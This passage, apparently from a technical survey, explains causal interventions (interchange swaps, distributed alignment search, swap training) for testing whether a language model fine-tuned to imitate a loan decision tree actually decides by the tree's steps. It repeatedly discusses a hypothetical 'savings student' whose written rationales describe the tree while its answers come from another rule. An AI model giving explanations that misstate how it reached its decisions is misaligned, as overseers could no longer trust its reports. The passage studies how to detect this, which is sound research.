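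τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

for every change i that has a counterpart in the tree. Here Lᵢ is the state of the network after the change, and H_ω(i) is the state of the tree after the matching change. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the change and then running the tree.

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so the part of the network that a researcher swaps need not be a group of units. Geiger and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no inputs and two hidden units that hold them at a 20-degree tilt. If only the first input is "yes", the units hold 0.94 and −0.34. If only the second is "yes", they hold 0.34 and 0.94. Each unit depends on both inputs, so copying one unit's value from another run would mix the two. Rotating the values by 20 degrees in the other direction gives two coordinates that each hold one input. A researcher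 can then swap one coordinate and rotate back.

Large networks rarely match a simple procedure exactly, so researchers measure how often the two give the same output. For the debt step, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, D ← s) = T(b, D ← s)]

The sum runs over n pairs of applicants, each made up of a base b and a source s. N(b, D ← s) is the student's answer for the base applicant when the part of the student aligned with D is set to its value for the source applicant. T(b, D ← s) is the tree's answer after the same swap, and 1[...] is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are the same applicant in every pair, the swap changes nothing and the formula gives the student's fidelity.

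### Searching for the debt step

Researchers don't know in advance which part of the network to swap. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns this from examples:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token and a number of coordinates that will stand for the debt step.
2. A rotation, random at first, turns the activations there into new coordinates.
3. For each pair of applicants, the chosen coordinates come from the source and the rest from the base. The program rotates the result back, and the student continues from there to an answer.
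4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the tree's answer after the swap more probable.

The student's own weights stay fixed throughout. (Researchers can also use such swaps to train the weights, which changes the student instead of examining it.) With a single coordinate, the search amounts to finding a direction v of length one, and the swap replaces the base activations h_b with

h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

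where h_s are the source activations. A probe learns from labels that give the result of the debt comparison. DAS never receives those labels, only the answers that the student should give after each swap.

### Swapping the debt result

The base applicant has a debt ratio of 46%, savings of $9,000 and three missed payments. The tree approves the loan because, for debt ratios above 40%, it checks savings and ignores missed payments. The source applicant has a debt ratio of 25%, savings of $9,000 and no missed payments, and the tree also approves this loan. If the base applicant's debt result changes to match the source's, "not above 40%", the tree checks missed payments instead of savings and denies the loan because there are more than two.

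The savings student still approves, since the savings haven't changed. A student that uses the linear score from earlier also approves, because lowering the debt ratio to 25% raises the base applicant's score from 45 − 46 + 18 − 15 = 2 to 23. The tree's prediction of a denial is distinctive because denying someone a loan for having less debt would be odd under any ordinary view of credit.

The choice of source also matters because the tree gives "deny" only if the swap carries over the debt result alone. Both applicants get "approve" before the swap, so carrying over the source's answer would leave the answer unchanged. Carrying over the missed payments along with the debt result would also give "approve".

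Random pairs of applicants would be much less informative. Suppose, as before, that savings above $5,000 and at most two missed payments coincide for 90% of applicants, and that half of the applicants in each group have a debt ratio above 40%. The debt swap changes the tree's answer only if the two applicants are on different sides of the debt limit and the base applicant is among the other 10%. That happens for

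½ × 10% = 5%

of the pairs. A student with perfect fidelity would therefore have an IIA of 95% even if the swapped activations had no effect at all, and the savings student would also score 95%. The researcher should count only pairs on which the student agrees with the tree before the swap and the tree's answer changes after it. On those pairs, both of these scores fall to zero.

How much a swap shows also depends on the layer. In the first layer, replacing the activations for "46%" with those for "25%" amounts to editing the application, so it shows no more than an ordinary test would. A swap in a later layer is more informative if the replaced part holds only the result of the comparison, which a researcher can check with a probe. If the probe can distinguish a debt ratio of 25% from one of 10% there, that part still contains the number, and the student may make the comparison later.

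### Recording the answer and the rationale separately

Suppose the student has learned to give a silent answer or an explanation on command, as in the joint training by Cahlik and colleagues. If the command comes after the application, the student's activations on the application are the same whichever command follows, because a language model's activations at one token don't depend on later tokens. The researcher can therefore make the same swap at the end of the application, then ask for the answer in one run and the explanation in another.

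| Silent answer | Rationale | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to "deny" | Changes to the missed-payments branch | The answer and the rationale both depend on the swapped debt result |
| Changes to "deny" | Stays the same | The student decides by this debt result but explains from something else |
| Stays "approve" | Changes to the missed-payments branch | The debt result produces the text but not the answer |
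| Stays "approve" | Stays the same | The student uses this part for neither, or makes up for the change elsewhere |

If both change, the rationale should read, "The debt ratio is 46%, which is not above 40%. There are three missed payments, which is more than two. Decision: deny." The false comparison is useful evidence because the ratio in the application is still 46%, so a student that compared the numbers again while writing would get the comparison right. This outcome would be the best evidence that the rationale describes what produced the answer. It would also be more specific than the patching correlation that Guo and colleagues found, because the researcher would know which step the swap had changed.

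If only the answer changes, the student probably makes the debt comparison a second time when it explains.

If only the rationale changes, the student may be the savings student, which needs the debt comparison only for its text. Or the student may have a separate debt comparison for its answers in another part of the network. To tell these cases apart, the researcher should run the search again with the silent answer as the target. If the student is the savings student, no part of the network should pass this second search.

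The result is hardest to interpret when neither changes, because the search may have chosen the wrong part, or later layers may have recomputed the debt result from the application.

Some students write the decision and then the reason in a single output. If the swap changes the decision, the new decision could lead the student to write a different reason, even if the swap had no direct effect on the reason. To separate the two effects, the researcher can keep the swap in place but supply the original decision, "approve", and let the student write the reason.

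### A sequence of tests or all of them at once

The debt swap can't distinguish the internal student, which follows one branch of the tree, from the parallel student, which checks the conditions for all four leaves. After the swap, the internal student compares the number of missed payments with two and denies the loan. The parallel student has already made that comparison. Reversing its debt result satisfies the conditions for the leaf with low debt and many missed payments, so it denies the loan too.

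For applicants with high debt, only the parallel student compares the number of missed payments with two. A researcher can therefore use only applicants with low debt to find the part of the student that holds the result of this comparison, then take that part's values from applicants with high debt. For example, suppose the base applicant has a debt ratio of 25%, savings of $3,000 and one missed payment, so the tree approves the loan.

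| Source of the missed-payments result | Internal student | Parallel student |
|---|---|---|
| 25% debt ratio, four missed payments | Deny | Deny |
| 46% debt ratio, no missed payments | The same answer for both of these sources | Approve |
| 46% debt ratio, four missed payments | The same answer for both of these sources | Deny |

As with the debt ratio, the swapped part must hold the result of the comparison, not the number of missed payments. Otherwise the internal student could make the comparison after the swap and look like the parallel student.

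A student might also make all three comparisons at once and then use the debt result to choose between the other two. It would behave like the parallel student in this table, but it would have a single place for the result of whichever second test applied. In the tree, a "yes" to the second test means approval when debt is high (enough savings) and denial when debt is low (too many missed payments). For example, the base applicant has a 46% debt ratio and $9,000 in savings, so the second result is "yes". An applicant with a 25% debt ratio and one missed payment gets a "no". Both are approved, but if the second applicant's "no" replaces the base applicant's "yes", the tree denies the loan. If the same swap inside the student changed its decisions to match the tree's across many pairs, that would be good evidence that the student selects a second test as the tree does. Failing to find a place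 where the swap works would be weaker evidence against this, because the search may have missed the right part of the student.

### Alpaca's price comparisons

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test of a large language model against a readable rule. The researchers studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion weights. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave the item's price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers kept the gap between the two amounts within $2.50 to $7.50, because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger.

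The researchers wrote four small programs that solve the task. The first checks the price against the lower limit in a separate step. The second checks each limit in its own step and outputs yes if the price passes both. The third finds the midpoint between the limits and checks how far the price is from it. The fourth treats the pair of limits as one unit. All four give the right answer for every price, so Alpaca's answers alone could not show which one it used.

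The researchers searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers with a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to use for each step. The table shows the highest IIA, in percent, that they found for each program, next to the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Program | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the lower limit | 90 | 50 |
| Checks of both limits | 86 | 50 |
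| Distance from the midpoint | 70 | 60 |
| Limits as one unit | 72 | 60 |

The programs with limit checks matched Alpaca about as well as Alpaca's own accuracy allowed, and the other two did only somewhat better than a random rotation. Each step took up only 5% to 10% of the coordinates at its location.

The alignments also worked in new settings. The researchers learned an alignment for the lower limit with prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with prices between $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 94% for the original limits and 95% for the new ones. For the program with two checks, the IIA was still 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With "True" or "False", the alignment got worse only in the last few layers at the final token, which suggests that Alpaca chose the wording of its answer after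 checking the limits.

On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the program with two checks still had an IIA of 71%. The researchers suggest that Alpaca was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer. But a program that always gives the right answer can't explain those errors, and the researchers say future work should model them too.

This is encouraging for the loan student, because a price limit is much like the tree's 40% debt limit. But Alpaca read its limits in the prompt, whereas a loan student must learn them in training. The two price checks also combine in a simple way, while the tree's debt result determines which other result counts. Matching both checks doesn't show whether Alpaca makes them together or one after the other, for the same reason that the debt swap can't. The study did not compare Alpaca's steps with any explanation Alpaca gave.

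Later work has examined how far results from such searches can be trusted.

### Maps that can fit any procedure

DAS uses a rotation, which can only mix activations linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, almost any procedure fits almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that some setting of each layer can produce each output. The procedure's steps must also fit into the network's order of computation.

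This could happen with the savings student if the test includes only applicants on whom it agrees with the tree. Its activations may still contain their debt ratios and missed payments, because it needs them to write the path. After the debt swap, a sufficiently flexible map could compute that the tree would now deny the loan, then produce the activations of someone with poor savings. The student would deny the loan, and the researcher would seem to have found a debt step that the student uses for its answers, but the map would have run the tree itself, like a probe that does its own calculation.

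Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. They tested a procedure whose first step is to work out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, this procedure reached an IIA of 100% even on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, it came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and the score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

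The flexible maps did much worse on test sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. They therefore see generalization as an important part of such tests.

They advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) somewhat supports that assumption. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. But researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, which would tend to miss such cases. In some of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even a linear map's IIA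 was higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task.

### Swaps that open an unused route

A linear swap can also change an answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units. The first and third units hold x, and the second is always 0. The output is

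0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is the same for every input. With base input 1 and source input 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap seems to have found where the network stores x, although it did not change the third unit. It used the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to change the normally constant second unit.

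The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming who received something. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Swapping values along the direction they found in one layer's internal units reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, and swapping all of that layer's internal units did not weaken the preference at all. They concluded that the swap along the direction had activated a route the model doesn't normally use.

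Swapping worked much better in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, where it changed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps there are less prone to this problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that the test, which removes the ineffective part, would also reject the third unit in the three-unit network, even though that unit does carry the number. By their calculation, once that part is removed, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

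That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a direction of length one, and restoring that length makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, because only one combination of the three units affects the output. This small network therefore can't show whether the test separates real directions from misleading ones. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the two directions' roles.

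The reply is more convincing about the experiments. The swap in GPT-2's internal units changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in the Alpaca study, and Wu and colleagues count the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

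In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can succeed just by carrying over the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. They recommend learning from many examples and testing on different ones. The loan swap can't succeed by carrying over an answer, because the base and source applicants start with the same answer.

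### Several procedures in one network

A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not always identify a single procedure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on". One such network had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough to try every group of units. They tested two procedures for the function and found 159 alignments with a perfect IIA, including some for each procedure.

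The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had fewer units available for each function.

These networks are far smaller than a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not arise in the same way at larger scales, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network.

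That reply works for differences that no applicant would notice, such as whether a student tests debt or missed payments first. But uniqueness matters if the lender wants to know whether the whole tree uses a single debt comparison, because further training could make separate copies differ.

### Safeguards for a loan student

The strongest evidence from the Alpaca study came from its controls. On a version of the same network with random weights, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about what a program could get by always giving the most common answer. In all the new settings, their IIA fell to 0%. A search on the loan student needs similar checks:

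1. Use a linear map with few coordinates in the residual stream, and choose the layers and the pass mark before seeing the results.
2. Learn the map from some applicants and test it on others, with amounts and wordings that did not appear in the search.
3. Run the same search on the student before fine-tuning, on a network with random weights, and with a random rotation. A similar score on any of them would mean that the student's training on the tree did not produce the result.
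4. Search for the steps of a wrong tree as well, such as the one with the savings and missed-payments tests exchanged. If this tree fits equally well, the search is too flexible.

The researcher can also build a savings student by fine-tuning a model on the savings rule's answers and the tree's paths. On pairs of applicants where the two rules agree before the swap, the search should find a debt step that changes this student's rationales but none that changes its silent answers. If it also finds one that changes the silent answers, then finding one in the real student is weak evidence that the real student's answers depend on a debt step.

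## Training the surrogate's steps into the network

Fine-tuning on written paths, as in *ReSS*, does not directly constrain the student's activations. A lender that wants the student to follow the tree when making decisions could instead set some of the student's weights to carry out the tree's tests, or include the activations in the training loss.

### Rules as starting weights

This idea is older than large language models. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that turns a set of rules into a small neural network before training. The network's connections match the dependencies between the rules.

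For the loan tree, let d, s and m again be 1 for high debt, good savings and many missed payments, and 0 otherwise. One unit could calculate 4d − 4s and switch on when the result is above 2, which happens only with high debt and low savings. Another could do the same with 4m − 4d, which is above 2 only with low debt and many missed payments. The network denies the loan if either unit is on.

Training on examples then adjusts the weights. Towell and Shavlik wanted this because the rules they started from could be incomplete or wrong, and they extracted the refined rules from the network afterwards. The adjustment is a drawback for a lender that wants to keep the tree. For example, if training changed the first unit to 4d − s, it would also switch on for applicants with high debt and good savings.

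Two recent systems keep the inserted calculation exact. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) calculated the weights for arithmetic circuits and added them to two language models without any training. On six-digit arithmetic, the models scored 99.17% and 100%, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiled a small story-writing network into 40 extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. In tests, the small network produced exactly the same text inside Qwen as it did on its own.

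A loan tree is much simpler than either of these, and its tests would run exactly as written. But Qwen's original layers contribute nothing while the story writer is working, so a tree added this way would be a separate program stored inside the language model. The lender would still have to check that the model passes the right numbers to the tree and uses its answer.

### Matching a compiled program's activations

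Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained a program's steps into GPT-2-large's existing layers. They wrote short programs in RASP, a language designed around the operations a transformer can perform. A compiler called Tracr turned each program into a small transformer in which every variable has a known place. They then trained GPT-2 so that a linear map of its activations would match the small transformer's activations, layer by layer. The loss has three parts:

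L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

- L_CE is the usual loss for giving the right answer.
- L_ALG = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(A hᵢ, cᵢ)] measures the mismatch in activations. Here hᵢ and cᵢ are the activations of GPT-2 and the small transformer after layer i, A is the linear map, and k is the number of layers in the small transformer.
- L_KL penalizes changes to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text.

L_ALG alone would only make the program's variables readable, as if the researchers were training the network to pass a probe. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore added a step that encourages GPT-2 to use them. After the last matched layer, they split each example's activations into the part that the linear map reads and the remainder. They kept the first part and replaced the remainder with that of another example in the same batch:

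h′ = P h_a + (h_b − P h_b)

where P picks out the part the map reads, and a and b are the two examples. For a loan student, the later layers would receive one applicant's tree variables mixed with everything else about another applicant. To give the first applicant's decision reliably, they would have to use the tree variables.

This step doesn't control how the earlier layers obtain those variables. A savings student could still use the savings rule to choose its answer, write that answer in the place reserved for the tree's decision, and store an unused debt comparison next to it.

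The three programs checked whether brackets balance, counted the x's in a string and added two numbers. GPT-2 reached 99.9% accuracy on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. With ordinary fine-tuning (the same training without L_ALG or the mixing step), it reached 100%, 99.8% and 99.7%.

To test whether GPT-2 used the program's variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to its activations on the bracket task. At every noise strength, noise in the directions that encode the program's answer did more damage than noise in the same number of random directions. This is good evidence that GPT-2 gets its answer from those directions, but it doesn't show that the bracket counts produced that answer. Testing that would require changing the counts at an earlier layer.

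They also tried unfamiliar inputs, only some of which the compiled program could handle. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Task | Unfamiliar input | Program can handle it | Tracr-Injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6 | 75.28 |
| Brackets | Three times as long | No | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Brackets | A new type of bracket | No | 99.1 | 84.3 |
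| Counting | Only x's | Yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting | z instead of y | Yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Counting | Three times as long | No | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Addition | Carrying through every digit | Yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The method helped with brackets, but GPT-2 did not behave like the program. It did well on long bracket strings that the program can't process and badly on counting problems that the program always gets right. The counting program ignores every letter except x, so replacing y with z should have made no difference, yet GPT-2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. A loan student with the same weakness might stop following the tree if the lender reworded its application form. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that GPT-2 probably does not represent the program's variables on inputs very different from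 its training data.

### Penalizing a swap that has the wrong effect

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents interchange intervention training, which trains the effects of a procedure's steps directly. The method chooses a place in the network for each step. It then swaps the activations there between two inputs and penalizes the network if its output differs from the procedure's output after the same swap.

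Take the earlier swap, in which a base applicant with a debt ratio of 46% gets the debt result of a source applicant with 25%. The swap changes the tree's answer from "approve" to "deny", so the loss is

−log p(deny | b, D ← s)

where p is the probability the student gives to "deny" for base applicant b after its debt step D takes its value from source s. If the student still gives "approve" a probability of 90%, the loss is −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30. If training raises "deny" to 95%, the loss falls to about 0.05.

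The correction changes how the later layers use the debt result. It also changes how the earlier layers calculate that result from "25%", because the swapped activations came from the source applicant's run. Without the swap, the savings student gives the same answer as the tree for both applicants, so training on answers alone would barely change it.

A small example by Geiger and colleagues shows that a network can give right answers without following the intended steps. The network should output "true" only if two inputs are both on, and each of its two hidden units is supposed to carry a different input. With both inputs on, the first unit holds 0.45 from its own input plus 0.05 from the other, and the second holds 0.50 plus 0.05. The total is 1.05, above the threshold of 1, so the network correctly outputs "true". But if the first unit's value is swapped for the one it has when only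 its own input is on, the total drops to 1.00 and the network wrongly outputs "false". The network answered all four inputs correctly but only 26 of 32 swaps. One training update on one swap corrected the other errors too.

### Training swaps and new inputs

If the loss is zero for every possible pair of inputs, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers can usually train on only a sample of pairs, so the result may not extend to the others.

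Geiger and colleagues tested this on a task with the same structure as the loan tree. Each input was a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to identify, much as the debt ratio determines whether savings or missed payments matter. Some digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. The table shows the percentages of correct answers and of swaps that had the right effect.

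| Training | Answers, training images | Answers, new images | Swaps, training images | Swaps, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Answers, plus making each digit readable by a classifier | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Extra images made by exchanging quarters | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Activation swaps within one position | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
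| Activation swaps between any positions | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |

The network trained on swaps within one position had the highest swap accuracy on the training images, but it failed almost completely on new ones. These swaps could never put a 2 at the top right, because no training image had one there. Swaps between positions could put one there, which probably explains why they worked. Similarly, a loan student trained on swaps between applicants with debt ratios of 20% to 60% might match the tree on all of them but differ from it at 75%.

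Making the digits readable didn't by itself help the network use them correctly on new images, but combining it with swaps between positions raised both scores on those images to about 96%. Even this combination has limits. In another experiment, a network that had to follow commands to move around a grid produced the right moves for only 14.72% of the commands that required an unfamiliar direction.

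Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences are logically related. A network trained on extra sentence pairs answered nearly perfectly but had very low swap accuracy. With swap training, both accuracies were close to 100%, as long as the researchers assigned the step to layer 6 or later. The network trained on extra pairs may still have used the step somewhere else, since the researchers tested only the places they had assigned.

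A student might also learn to handle swaps as a special case. In the two-input example, a swap can put the network in a state that no real input produces. A loan student could in principle use its trained debt step only when that step conflicts with its other activations, and decide ordinary applications some other way.

After swap training, parts of the network with no assigned step can still affect the answer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found this in small transformers trained until every swap in a validation set had the right effect. The researchers therefore added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped the activations of those parts, and this largely removed the parts' influence. For the loan tree, a researcher would first have to assign places to the savings and missed-payments comparisons as well. Otherwise, the penalty would discourage the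 student from using them.

### Swap training for explanations

Researchers have since adapted swap training to other problems. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to train networks that predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes, and notes that the results can depend on which part of the network represents which step.

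*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) used it to train a model to explain the decisions of a fixed classifier. The classifier judges images and text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to recover the decision from GPT-2's output, and training makes this copy respond to swaps as the original does.

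The researchers altered the internal representation and tested whether the copy's decision changed with the classifier's. The full method scored highest in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. However, this score measures agreement on the decision, not on the reason for it. The copy also takes as input the scores GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary, rather than the written sentence, so it could recover the decision from differences in those scores that no reader would see.

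In one example, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest this reveals a shortcut. That is possible, and a simple test would be to give the classifier a colour version of the picture.

### Making an agent use its own messages

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, tied an agent's messages to its behaviour by sometimes making the message the agent's only record of what it had learned. The agent moved around a simulated building with a duck in each of four rooms. Each duck had a nonsense name, such as "dax", and the agent had to collect the one it was told to. It also produced a message about which duck was in which room.

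Feeding the message back to the agent had almost no effect on its behaviour, because its memory already held the same information. The researchers therefore sometimes reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode and passed on only the message. In the most successful version, the agent kept playing for rewards after the reset, so it had to learn to use the message. In two other versions, it learned to recover either the memory or the behaviour it would have had without the reset.

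The researchers tested the agents with false messages that placed the wanted duck in a random room. Agents trained with resets went to that room much more often than agents trained without them, which went there about as often as expected by chance. When the messages were sentences instead of fixed codes, the effect was weaker and training the agent to recover its memory hardly worked.

A changed message had its effect only after Roy and colleagues reset the agent's memory. Their test therefore shows that the agent can act on its message when it has little other information, but not that it does so when its memory is intact. Similarly, if the application is sometimes hidden during training after the loan student writes its path, the student might still ignore the path whenever it can see the application.

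### Students with a known mechanism

Researchers can test probes and interventions on networks with built-in steps, because they know what these tools should find. Gupta and colleagues built 86 small transformers for this purpose. Transformers compiled directly from programs are less suitable because most of their weights are zero, whereas the trained versions have weights more like those of ordinary networks.

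The researchers used 16 of these transformers to compare methods for finding the connections that carry out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did badly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

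The networks had unusually small gradients, which put some of the methods at a disadvantage and may have influenced this result. The gradients may have been small because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks to a perfect score on swaps. The networks are also tiny and perform only one task each, so a method that works on them could still fail on a large language model.

In the loan case, one researcher could train the debt step into a student, and a second could look for it without being told the layer or direction. If the second researcher's probes and searches miss it, their failure to find a debt step in the lender's real student is little evidence that the step is absent. If they find it, that is only modest evidence that they would find a step the student had learned from text, because such a step might be spread over many places in the network.

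The same student could help test explanations, provided that its swap training covered only silent answers. The researcher would swap the debt result and ask the student for the path. If the student then wrote about missed payments instead of savings, its explanation would depend on the same debt result as its answer, even though the swap training had not taught that connection. If the training had also included explanations after swaps, the student would have learned to write "46%, which is not above 40%" whenever that matched the swapped result, and passing the test would be much weaker evidence of this dependence.
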